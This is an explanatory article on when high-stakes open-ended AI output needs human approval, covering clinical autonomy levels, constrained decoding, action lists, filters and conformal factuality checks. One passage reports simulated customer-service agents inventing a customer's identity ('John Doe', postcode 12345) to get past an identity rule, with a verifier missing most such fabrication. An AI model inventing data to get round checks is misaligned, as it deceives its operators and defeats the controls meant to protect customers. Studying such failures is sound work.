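# Human Review or Autonomous Operation for Open-Ended AI Output in High-Stakes Work

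## What are open-ended generation and human-in-the-loop operation?

In open-ended generation, an AI system produces output that has no single correct version and whose possible forms nobody can list in advance, such as a letter, a treatment plan, a computer program, or a series of actions on a hospital's records. Most of it now comes from large language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text, and from agents, which connect such a model to software tools so that it can act as well as write. In human-in-the-loop operation, a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. Organisations that want to use open-ended systems where mistakes have serious consequences usually offer human approval as the safeguard. People disagree about how good a safeguard it is, partly because they use "in the loop" for several different arrangements.

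### Bounded and open-ended output

Some hospitals run a program that uses a patient's pulse, blood tests and other records to estimate how likely that patient is to deteriorate. Its output is a score, say from 0 to 100. This output is bounded, meaning the designers knew every value it could take before they switched the program on, so they could decide in advance what staff should do at each one. The hospital can also test how good the score is by running the program in the background, logging the scores without showing them to anyone, and comparing them with what happened to the patients. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent deployment. It reveals how often the program would raise an alarm, how many deteriorating patients it would catch, and whether it works as well for one group of patients as for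 another. The patients' outcomes are an independent reference, a source of truth whose errors are not tied to the program's.

Now suppose the hospital asks a language model for a written assessment of the same patient. Two competent doctors would write two different assessments, both acceptable, so there is no answer key. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes this contrast central to its account of why oversight has become harder. In that account, overseers of older systems checked whether one prediction was right, while users of generative systems must judge long text or code that often has no single correct answer. Text also allows kinds of error that a single number does not, such as inventing a fact, or omitting the allergy that mattered even though every sentence is true. Poursoltan and colleagues include omissions, factual errors and unsupported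 statements among the things to measure in generated text. Measuring them requires a human or machine reader with some standard to compare the text against.

With agents, the output is a sequence of steps. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions so, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list every possible action sequence and failure, and testing before release cannot cover them all.

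Bounded output, such as a risk score, can still be badly wrong. "Bounded" describes the range of possible outputs, not the model, so a language model that may only pick one of four approved replies produces bounded output.

### What makes work high-stakes

Work is high-stakes when an error can do severe harm that nobody can undo, and the harm falls on people who did not choose the risk. A trader who loses their own savings on a bad tip suffers a severe loss but chose the risk, unlike a patient whose clinic adopts an AI system or a defendant whose judge consults one. People who did not choose the risk seldom have a role in oversight either. Poursoltan and colleagues define the "human" in their human-in-the-loop category as health system staff, not patients, and Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that writers rarely apply the phrase to the people a decision is about.

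Harm can be more or less reversible. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) discuss AI that acts physically on patients, for example by assisting in surgery or moving a patient in bed. They propose a property called recoverability, with four components: whether staff can detect a failure, whether they can interrupt it, whether they can reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences stay within limits. They argue that competence is necessary, but that even a system that performs well should have little authority to act if patients could not recover from its credible failures. The proposal is conceptual, and Liu and Liu call for empirical validation.

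The same components apply to text. A wrong sentence in a draft is easy to fix before somebody sends it, but may be impossible to fix once a patient has read it and swallowed the tablet. A severe error is therefore one that causes serious or irreversible harm *if it takes effect*, and the purpose of review is to prevent it from taking effect.

### In the loop, on the loop, autonomous

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop operation are most clearly defined by what happens when the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a human in the loop as a "gate", because no output takes effect without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is a "switch", because the system releases its outputs by default and the person can stop, change or override them. Autonomous operation is a wider term than human-on-the-loop operation. It covers every case in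 which outputs take effect without a person approving each one, whether or not anyone is watching.

Under this test, even a nurse who signs every draft without reading it is in the loop, because nothing proceeds without the signature. An attentive controller who watches every action of a machine and could halt it is only on the loop. The labels describe the person's position in the process, not how well the person checks. Baum and Laux state that the right position is typically necessary for effective oversight, but that the person also needs the information, ability and authority to use it.

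"On the loop" is the looser of the two terms. Baum and Laux separate a supervisor who watches live, and can step in before an output takes effect, from one who reads the logs at the end of the week and can only improve later outputs. Yet Poursoltan and colleagues use "human-on-the-loop" for this delayed review, in which the system acts first and staff look afterwards. Both usages are defensible, so when a clinic reports having a human on the loop, it remains unclear whether that person could have stopped a message before it went out. Human Rights Watch ran into the same problem with weapons in 2012. It counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because it judged the supervision too limited to matter.

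The time available often determines which arrangement is possible. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends a human in the loop for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and a human on the loop where people may be too slow to approve each action. Where regular contact with an operator is impossible, it lets the machine operate on its own.

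Some of the confusion over "human in the loop" comes from the phrase's history. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three fields that gave the human different jobs: preventing unintended harm in aviation, authorising consequential actions in the debate over autonomous weapons, and supplying the labels and corrections from which machine-learning systems learned. The phrase's engineering ancestor also differs from the current definition. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which operators now and then program "a computer that itself closes an autonomous control loop". Today most people would call that being on the loop. Wilson and colleagues add that learning loops were never meant to provide oversight. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for the use of "human in the loop" to suggest a safety that nobody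 has demonstrated. They advise asking what effect the person has on the decision and what evidence there is for it. That seems right, and the question needs repeating over time, since Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI wears away the skills an overseer needs.

### Autonomy is a matter of degree, and it belongs to a task

The example used from here on is an invented clinic that has an AI assistant for messages patients send through its website. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, writes that her knee hurts and asks whether she can take ibuprofen. The usual answer is no, because the two together raise the risk of serious bleeding. A good reply also suggests another painkiller, asks whether she has already taken any ibuprofen, and tells her which signs of bleeding need urgent attention. This is an ordinary task, and Poursoltan and colleagues use draft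 replies to patient messages as one of their examples of generated text that a clinician reviews.

Whether the assistant is autonomous depends on which part of its work is meant. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each to a different extent. The clinic's assistant might collect the patient's medicine list and latest clotting test by itself, do most of the work of spotting the interaction, and suggest a reply, but be unable to send it.

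They used a ten-level scale for the extent of automation, from a person who gets no help to a computer that acts and ignores the person. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. Baum and Laux argue that this one-level step changes the person's role in kind, from gate to switch. If the nurse is at lunch, the reply to the warfarin patient waits at level 5 but goes out at level 6 once the time to veto it has passed.

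The model also doesn't determine how autonomous an agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes one agent at five levels of autonomy. The model, the tools and the request for help with economic research stay the same, and only the user's role changes. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent offers search terms and summaries. At the third, the agent plans and does the work, and the user comments. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a program that only does arithmetic run unattended all day.

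One machine can also have different degrees of autonomy for different tasks, so any description of its autonomy has to specify the task. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene.

### Five levels for clinical AI

Medicine now has a scale built on these ideas. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) defines five levels, A0 to A4. Each level is assigned to a task paired with an action in a specific workflow, so the same assistant can be at A3 for appointment reminders and at A1 for doses. The levels apply to the warfarin message as follows:

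| Level | What the assistant does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Finds the patient's medicine list, her last clotting test and the leaflet's passage on painkillers | A nurse works out the answer, writes it and sends it |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends advising against ibuprofen and gives the reason | The nurse accepts or rejects the advice, then writes and sends the reply |
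| A2, human-confirmed execution | Writes the whole reply and fills in an order for a new clotting test, both ready to go | The nurse reads, corrects and approves; until then nothing leaves the clinic |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Sends the reply itself, because the clinic has put painkiller questions on its permitted list; hands the case over if the patient mentions bleeding | Nobody approves this reply; staff take the cases handed over and may read a sample later |
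| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Looks after her pain relief and warfarin for weeks, checking in, ordering tests and changing the plan as results arrive | Staff supervise the arrangement as a whole, not its single steps |

Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on the scale. One of them, the action-enablement boundary, lies between A1 and A2, where the system begins to prepare actions that are ready to execute. The advice at A1 and the draft at A2 could contain the same mistake, but it can reach the patient more easily at A2. The nurse can send the draft with a click, whereas at A1 the nurse has to think about what to say and write the reply. Liu and Liu therefore require the approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The moment of approval is the review point, the place in the workflow where a person examines what the AI has produced.

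The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the system acts without anyone authorising the particular case at the time. Human review before the system acts then depends on escalation, in which the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. If the assistant fails to recognise "my gums have been odd lately" as a possible sign of bleeding, no nurse will see the message before the patient gets her answer.

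Other writers draw the important line in nearly the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats its Level 3, where advice gives way to delegated execution, as the critical transition. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, treats drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency. This agreement is useful, but it only concerns how to classify systems. Liu and Liu state that working through examples does not establish that delegated action is safe, and a scale cannot show that the nurse at A2 catches the mistakes that would get through at A3.

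The levels also don't imply that every system should become more autonomous. Liu and Liu call greater autonomy optional and expect A1 or A2 to remain appropriate for some uses, and Poursoltan and colleagues take the same view of their own categories. Still, clinics face pressure to increase autonomy because they have more patients than staff time. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a Utah programme that allows AI models to refill prescriptions as a sign of the demand. A clinic that wants to increase autonomy can do so in stages, removing case-by-case approval step by step as evidence accumulates, with set conditions for restoring it.

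How much autonomy the clinic can safely give the assistant with the warfarin message depends first on whether the output can be bounded. If pharmacists have approved a reply for each common question about painkillers, the assistant only has to choose among them. If the reply must be free text, the next question is whether someone can check it in parts, which is called decomposition. Here, that would mean checking separately whether warfarin is on the patient's medication list and whether ibuprofen interacts with it, but these checks would miss a warning that the assistant left out. If neither approach is enough, the answer depends on whether a nurse with a full inbox can review the whole reply well enough despite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

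## Which AI outputs can be confined to a known set?

Designers have five common ways to limit a language model's output. From strictest to loosest, they can make the model choose among approved answers, fill in a template, write only text that fits a grammar, or take only listed actions, or they can let it write freely and then filter the text. Each method provides some guarantee, but often a weaker one than its users assume.

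### Five methods and their guarantees

Suppose the clinic's pharmacists write forty replies to common questions about painkillers, and the model may only return the number of one of them. A pharmacist has then read every sentence a patient could receive. This review covers the wording of the replies but not the choice between them, so the model can still send the warfarin patient a reply meant for somebody who takes no other medicines.

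A template allows a little more variety: "Because you take ___, please do not take ___. You can take ___ instead." If the blanks are filled from lists of ten medicines, eight painkillers and five alternatives, the template has 400 possible versions. A pharmacist could read them all in a day and delete the dangerous ones. If a blank accepts free text, the pharmacist can vouch only for the words around it.

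Constrained decoding restricts a language model's output as the model writes it. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break a given grammar to zero, and the model picks from the rest. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a commercial version. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields of a record and the type of value each may hold. Software turns the schema into a grammar and works out, after every token, which tokens may come next. For example, an opening brace is valid at the start of a record but not halfway through a field's name. With training alone, OpenAI's model matched complicated schemas in 93% of the company's tests, and adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%.

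The guarantee is that the output will have the right form, but it doesn't hold if the model refuses the request or runs out of space before it finishes, so some outputs still fail in practice. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their structured-output modes on 2,761 examples and found that 98.8% and 98.3% of their outputs, respectively, complied with the schema. Developers can also use constrained decoding to build the two stricter methods, since a schema can restrict a field to a fixed list of values. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, allows up to 1,000 listed values per schema, as well as minimum and maximum values for numbers.

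Agents can be limited to a list of permitted actions. Software between the model and the clinic's systems carries out a request only if it is on the list and within set limits. The clinic's assistant might be able to book an appointment, or order a clotting test at most once a week for each patient, but not change a dose. Utah's prescription programme uses such a list for the drugs an AI may refill. Whatever the model writes, no unlisted action takes effect, as long as the software works and the agent has no other route into the records.

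Filters are the loosest method. The model writes freely, and a word list, a classifier or a second model then approves or blocks the text. g-AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients, has an agent that screens its messages for individual medical advice. A filter guarantees only that the released text passed its check. A filter that blocks messages recommending "ibuprofen" by name will let through a message recommending Nurofen, a brand of ibuprofen. Filters that look only at words also have no record of what happened earlier, so they cannot check, for instance, whether a customer gave the required identification at the start of the conversation (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026, *The Verifier Tax*). A filter built to catch bad sentences will also usually miss omissions.

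### A valid field can hold a wrong dose

Suppose the clinic's schema requires the patient's current warfarin dose to be a number of milligrams between 0.5 and 15. The patient takes 3 mg, but the model writes 5. The output passes every format check because the field is present and contains a number within the range. The limits would usefully reject a dose of 50 mg, but they can't catch this error because they contain no information about this patient.

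Errors of this kind are common. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each field of the output with a checked answer. Nearly all the outputs had the right form. The best model got 83.0% of the values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents, and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, produced valid output for about 99% of records but an entirely correct record for only about 47%.

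Those scores exaggerate the problem somewhat. The benchmark required exact matches, so it marked "United States" wrong where the answer was "American" and penalized correct lists in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues, whose company's own model ranked sixth, also switched off the models' reasoning where they could. But *SO-Bench* (2025), an earlier test with images, found a similar gap. The best model's output fitted the schema nearly 98% of the time, but no model got more than 20% of whole records right, even with approximate matching.

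A schema can itself cause errors. OpenAI warns that a model will try to fill in the fields even when the input is unrelated to them, and may invent values. OpenAI's schemas also require every field, so if a patient never mentions her dose, the model has to write one anyway unless the developer has allowed an empty value.

### What happens when the right answer is not on the list

The mathematics of constrained decoding is simple enough to show when a constraint helps. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, compare a model's chance of giving the correct answer with and without the constraint, keeping the prompt, the expected format and the model's prior reasoning the same. If the correct answer is in the permitted set, then

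P(correct, with constraint) = P(correct, without constraint) / Z

where Z is the share of probability that the permitted tokens held at each step on the way to the correct answer, multiplied over all the steps. Z is never more than 1, so the chance of a correct answer cannot fall.

For example, suppose the model has to name a painkiller for the warfarin patient. Unconstrained, it would name paracetamol 60% of the time, ibuprofen 15% of the time, and write something else 25% of the time. The clinic's list, which serves all its patients, contains only those two drugs. Constraining the model to the list removes the 25% and divides the other probabilities by 0.75, so paracetamol, the right answer, rises to 80%, and ibuprofen, which is dangerous for this patient, rises to 20%. Both become more likely because the constraint excludes only answers outside the list.

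Now suppose she has mentioned black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and the right answer is "call us now". That answer isn't on the list, so its probability is zero, and the model will recommend a painkiller regardless of what it would have written without the constraint. Nguyen and colleagues' proof also covers this case, showing that a constraint that excludes every correct answer reduces accuracy to zero.

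Researchers disagree about whether constraints also make a model's reasoning worse. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, became less accurate when they had to answer in a set format. Most of the loss came from asking for the format, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for masking tokens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes most of the effect to masking, with losses ranging from 1.2 points on one model to 25.3 on another. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven models under matched conditions and found that masking did no harm. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, offers the partial explanation that the loss depends on how close a model already is to its limits. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet scored 88.7% in the set format and 89.3% without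 it, while the smaller Claude Haiku lost 36 points, largely because its answers ran out of space.

This loss of accuracy is probably manageable for a clinic. Lee and colleagues found little or no loss in most recent closed models, and both they and Fan recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely before putting its answer in the required format. Techniques like this don't help when the right answer isn't on the list.

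### Why nobody can test all the free text

A 200-word reply with only two acceptable choices for each word has 2 to the power of 200 possible versions, or about 10^60. A computer checking a billion replies a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^27. Real writers have far more than two choices for each word, so the true number of possible replies is much larger.

The number of possible outputs is only part of the difficulty. A program that multiplies two numbers also has unlimited possible outputs, but its error rate is easy to measure because anybody can mark a sample of its answers right or wrong. Free text is much harder to mark. Relins and Birks (2026) make this argument about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. Developers of a narrow tool, such as a program that matches faces, must first define the task and collect examples with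 known answers. That work settles what counts as an error, so they can calculate how often errors happen and whether they fall more heavily on one group. Findings about such a tool in one police force are also some evidence about the same tool in another, because the task stays the same.

A general-purpose model that summarises a witness statement has no such definition, so there is no set of correct answers to check its summaries against. Relins and Birks add that a summary can combine correct facts through faulty reasoning. Whether a summary is fit for use depends on its facts, completeness, framing and relevance, and how much each matters varies with the task and the reader. They conclude that nobody can quantify accuracy over unbounded outputs.

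This conclusion is a little too strong. A hospital can ask three doctors to grade 500 letters against an agreed list of faults and report the share with a serious one. That figure is useful, but unlike the error rate of a face-matching program, it depends on the graders and the list. It is also much less useful to another hospital with different patients and a different list. Relins and Birks are right that such a figure has to be measured at each place of use, at some expense.

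Computer scientists can prove some things about free text without reading a sample. BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that a model's response to a particular prompt will pass an automatic check. It explores the possible responses as a tree, one token at a time, starting with the most probable branches. Suppose finished responses that pass account for 70% of the probability, finished responses that fail for 12%, and unfinished ones for 18%. The chance of passing must then lie between 70% and 88%. More exploration narrows the range, and the limits are valid whenever the program stops.

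Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to three properties: whether a response leaks a real email address, whether code matches known insecure patterns, and whether a classifier rates the text as toxic. They used five open-weight models and prompts designed to provoke bad output. For Gemma-3-12B, they proved that 281 of 300 prompts had less than a 90% chance of a non-toxic response. The insecure-code results were often inconclusive. For Qwen3-4B, 143 of 300 prompts were still unresolved when BEAVER stopped.

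The responses were at most 32 tokens long (about 25 words), or 16 tokens for email addresses. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which a clinic that rents a closed model does not have. Each proof holds for only one exact prompt. With an open model, the clinic could prove an upper limit on the chance that a very short reply to one exact message contains the word "ibuprofen". It could not prove that the advice is good, because no reliable automatic check for good advice exists. An AI judge could do the checking, but the proof would then be about the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

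### Limiting words and limiting actions

A designer may be able to limit a system's actions to a known set even when its possible statements are too varied to list. For example, an airline's assistant can talk freely with a customer even if the conversation can only end in a new booking, a refund up to a fixed sum, or a transfer to a member of staff. The airline then knows the most that one conversation could cost it in refunds, without having to predict what the assistant will say.

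A list of permitted actions prevents harm only to the extent that the harm comes from the assistant's actions. At the clinic, much of it comes from what the assistant says. If the assistant tells the warfarin patient that ibuprofen is fine, she may take some from her own cupboard, and the list can't stop her. The list therefore protects the clinic's records and prescriptions better than it protects patients who read the assistant's advice.

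The distinction helps with a dispute over "wrappers", the software and instructions that package a general-purpose model for one job. Relins and Birks hold that a system built on such a model remains general-purpose, however narrow its task appears. They extend this to chains of programs, arguing that if a general-purpose model performs any step, such as extracting fields from free text for a later program to use, its weaknesses carry through, and an organisation should treat the whole chain as general-purpose when it assesses safety.

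A wrapper can restrict a model to sorting patients' messages into "urgent", "today" and "routine". Staff can then label 2,000 old messages, run the model on them, and count how often it marks an urgent message as routine. This gives an error rate in the same sense as a purpose-built classifier's. The argument that accuracy is unmeasurable does not apply here, because restricting the output to three labels gives it a standard of correctness. Relins and Birks are still right that the clinic can't rely on evidence from elsewhere and has to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

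The wrapper also limits the consequences, since a model that can only sort messages cannot send one. But the worst permitted choice may still do serious harm. Labelling a message "routine" could be fatal for a patient who is bleeding internally. A wrapper also does little when people act on free text inside the chain. One of Relins and Birks's examples is a summary of an incident report, which a supervisor reads when deciding whether to escalate a concern about somebody's safety. The supervisor has only two options, but misleading summaries could consistently lead to the wrong one. Relins and Birks's rule is a good guide to what evidence an organisation needs, but it goes too far if it implies that a wrapper makes no difference to the risk.

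### More autonomy, more structure

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisations should add constraints as they remove people, which it calls the autonomy paradox. An autonomous system acts quickly and at scale, which multiplies the harm from small errors, and in dangerous settings rare failures can outweigh the routine successes. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence of safety. Instructions in a prompt can't replace constraints, because nothing forces the model to follow them.

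One recommended arrangement for partial autonomy is "propose-then-certify." The model proposes an action, and separate software checks it against fixed limits, then approves it, corrects it to the nearest allowed action, or falls back on a cautious default. The software logs each correction, and repeated corrections are a reason to shrink the list of permitted actions or call in a person. On electricity grids, this kind of automation is changing people's work. Operators used to carry out adjustments that a program recommended, but as control becomes automatic, engineers increasingly write the limits that the controllers must stay within.

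The paper is conceptual and doesn't test the arrangement. Its best examples also come from fields with exact limits, such as the capacity of a power line. A clinic can write a limit like "no more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day", but it would struggle to write one for "mention whatever this patient most needs to know".

Checks also cost money and can stop the work. Sah and colleagues measured this with simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, in which agents had to follow rules such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. Some agents acted directly, while others had a verifier (the same model with different instructions) that could reject an action and require another. Over 2,970 conversations, agents with planning and verification steps used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those that acted directly.

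Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of the forbidden actions, but the agents seldom found a permitted way to finish the job. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. In the shop, the larger model succeeded at about 21% of tasks with or without the verifier, and broke a rule in nearly all of them. It often made up a customer's identity. When a customer would not give their details, one agent tried "John Doe" and the postcode 12345, and gained access. The interception figure is hard to reconcile with the same paper's audit, which found invented data in 93.7% of that model's conversations in the shop. The verifier seems to have missed most of the invented data.

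Sah and colleagues used two small open models, much weaker than the best current agents, so their success rates are weak evidence of what a clinic would see today. The overhead is more likely to carry over to stronger agents, since it comes from running additional steps. They propose a stricter check, in which ordinary software rejects any customer number the agent did not retrieve earlier in the conversation. They did not test this check, but it needs no judgement from a model, so it is closer to a list of permitted actions than to a filter.

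### Testing whether a task can be bounded

An AI confined to a permitted set of outputs can't do a task well if the right answer is often outside that set. A clinic can test for this before it builds anything by collecting a few hundred past patient messages and asking clinicians to write the reply each patient should have received, without showing them the proposed list or template. It then asks four questions.

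1. Could the list have expressed the clinicians' reply, with nothing important lost? If it could not in a large share of cases, the task is open-ended.
2. Do the remaining cases have a way out? The list needs an entry such as "pass to a nurse", and the model has to choose it when nothing else fits. The clinic can measure how often it does.
3. Does the list stop growing? If each new batch of messages requires as many new entries as the last one did, the list will never be complete.
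4. Do two clinicians, working separately, choose the same entry? If they often differ, the list has bounded the output without settling what counts as correct, and an error rate will mean little.

Questions about common painkillers would probably pass, because the forty replies cover most of them and a patient who mentions odd gums or black stools goes to a nurse. A letter explaining a patient's three weeks in hospital fails at the first question. Its value lies in the details of that stay, so a list containing the right letter would need an entry for every patient. The hospital can still restrict the drug names to a list and the doses to a range, and stop the software from acting on the letter, but the account of what happened to the patient and why has to remain free text.

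## When can an open-ended output be checked in parts?

A letter about a patient's three weeks in hospital has to be free text, but the hospital may still be able to check it in parts. One method, called decomposition, uses software to split a text into single claims, look for evidence for each one and score how well the evidence supports it. The software then removes poorly supported claims or flags them for a person. If this worked perfectly, staff would only have to read the flagged claims. Decomposition catches some false statements, and under certain conditions it comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it is much worse at finding what a text leaves out.

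### Splitting a text into claims

The sentence "The patient, who takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat, came in on 3 May with a bleeding ulcer" contains at least four claims: the patient takes warfarin, the warfarin is for an irregular heartbeat, the patient came in on 3 May, and the patient had a bleeding ulcer. Any one of them could be wrong while the others are right.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build *FActScore*, which measures the share of a text's claims that a chosen source supports. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people, and paid workers to split the biographies into claims and check each one against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

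Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. Their program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each claim is true. With the best variant for each system, the automatic score came within two percentage points of the human one. However, an average can be accurate even when verdicts on single claims are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. ChatGPT was the better judge of single claims, but most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported ones. An accurate average is therefore not enough for a hospital that wants to catch the one wrong dose in a letter.

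The score also assumes that every claim is clearly supported or not, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, lists the same assumptions. These assumptions suit biographies fairly well but medical letters badly, because a wrong admission date counts as much as a wrong dose.

A citation alone does not show that a claim is supported. Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of Perplexity's supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines a stricter format, in which a model backs its clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but deciding whether it fully supports the claim still takes judgement.

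### How many errors the checkers catch

The best recent evidence from medicine on checking claims automatically is discouraging. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) used AI answers to questions about mental health and pregnancy in which clinicians had marked the factual errors. Their software split the answers into claims, searched 30 million passages of medical literature, and had a language model judge each claim. On 281 claims whose labels five clinicians had double-checked, GPT-5.4 with the best search tool refuted only 25.6% of the claims that the clinicians considered wrong. Counting "no evidence" and "ambiguous" verdicts as warnings too raised the share of wrong claims flagged to 55.8%, but more than half of the warnings were then false alarms.

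The same set-up refuted 81.4% of the false claims in SciFact, a benchmark of claims that experts wrote from research papers, most of which were in the collection it searched. It refuted only 33.7% of the false claims in a COVID-19 benchmark, where much of the evidence came from news and other websites outside the collection. High scores on ready-made claims are therefore weak evidence about free text, because nobody has made sure that evidence exists for the claims in it.

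GPT-5.4 still caught 25.6% of the errors when it used eight times as many reasoning tokens, and searching the web instead of the collection lowered the figure to between 15% and 17%. The model's reasoning about the passages was sound for 89% of the claims. The passages were the bigger problem, since only 14.5% of those the best tool found met every criterion, such as being about the right group of patients. Stronger models have come out since and may do better, but better reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. Huang and colleagues recommend passing uncertain, high-stakes cases to a medical expert.

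### Fifty claims at 99%

Even very reliable claims add up to unreliable documents. Suppose a discharge summary (the letter a hospital writes when a patient goes home) contains fifty claims, each with a 99% chance of being correct, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all fifty are correct is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

so about four summaries in ten contain an error. For 90% of summaries to be entirely correct, each claim would have to be 99.8% reliable. For 99% of them, it would have to be 99.98%.

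Real errors are seldom independent, because one misread chart can produce several false claims. If each claim is still 99% reliable, there is an average of one error for every two summaries. But the share of error-free summaries could be anywhere from 50%, if no summary has more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same few summaries.

By the same calculation, if a checker catches a quarter of the false claims, roughly what GPT-5.4 managed, and staff correct them, the share of error-free summaries rises from 60% to 69%. A checker that caught 90% would raise it to 95%. Neither figure accounts for omissions.

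### Conformal factuality

In practice, nobody knows how reliable each claim is or how the errors are related. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to control the share of error-free texts without knowing either. The user picks an acceptable error rate, α, and the method deletes enough doubtful claims that everything left in a text is correct with probability at least 1 − α.

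1. Collect a calibration set of n past texts from the model, and have people mark every claim in them true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto had the model answer the same prompt five more times and counted how many of the new answers contained the claim.
3. For each calibration text, find its safe threshold, which is the lowest score at which deleting everything below it leaves only true claims, and at which any stricter cut-off would do so too.
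4. Sort the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
5. In each new text, delete every claim that scores below q.

Suppose a hospital has 99 marked letters and accepts an error rate of 10%. Then (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th lowest safe threshold. A new letter's safe threshold is unknown, but if the letter is like the old ones, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than q, in which case cutting at q leaves only true claims.

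The guarantee holds for any scoring method, although a poor one will delete many true claims along with the false ones. The number of marked letters limits how strong a guarantee the hospital can choose, since α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 99 letters, the hospital can choose at most 99%, and 99.9% would require 999 letters.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Removing about half the claims from the biographies raised the share that were entirely correct from about 25% to about 80%. On mathematics problems, removing about a tenth of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

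The proof assumes that the new cases and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. A hospital breaks this assumption when it switches to another model or opens a children's ward. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such changes in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*. When they set the threshold with claims from GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones made the share fall sharply. Putting similar falsehoods into the calibration set restored the target, but the stricter threshold left many more answers empty, and an empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claim.

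The guarantee is also an average over all cases, as Mohri and Hashimoto point out. If one letter in ten is about a patient on warfarin, a system could meet a 90% target with an error in every warfarin letter and none in the others. A hospital would have to calibrate separately for each group it worries about, and mark enough letters from each group to do so.

### Claims that depend on one another

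Deleting claims one by one can damage an argument. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational starts from the assumption that it equals a fraction p/q. It follows that p² = 2q², and therefore that p² is even. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) uses this example to show that the claim "p² is even" is valid only if the equation p² = 2q² stays in the text.

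*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a stricter standard, under which each claim must follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and earlier claims. A language model draws a graph of which claims rely on which, and when the filter deletes a claim, it also deletes whatever relied on it. The method then calibrates the threshold as before. On competition mathematics, 90% of the filtered answers met the stricter standard, and the filter kept about 80% of the claims. The graphs made no sense for biographies, in which most facts don't follow from one another. A medical letter is probably a mixture, since its treatment plan depends on the diagnosis but its dates don't depend on other claims.

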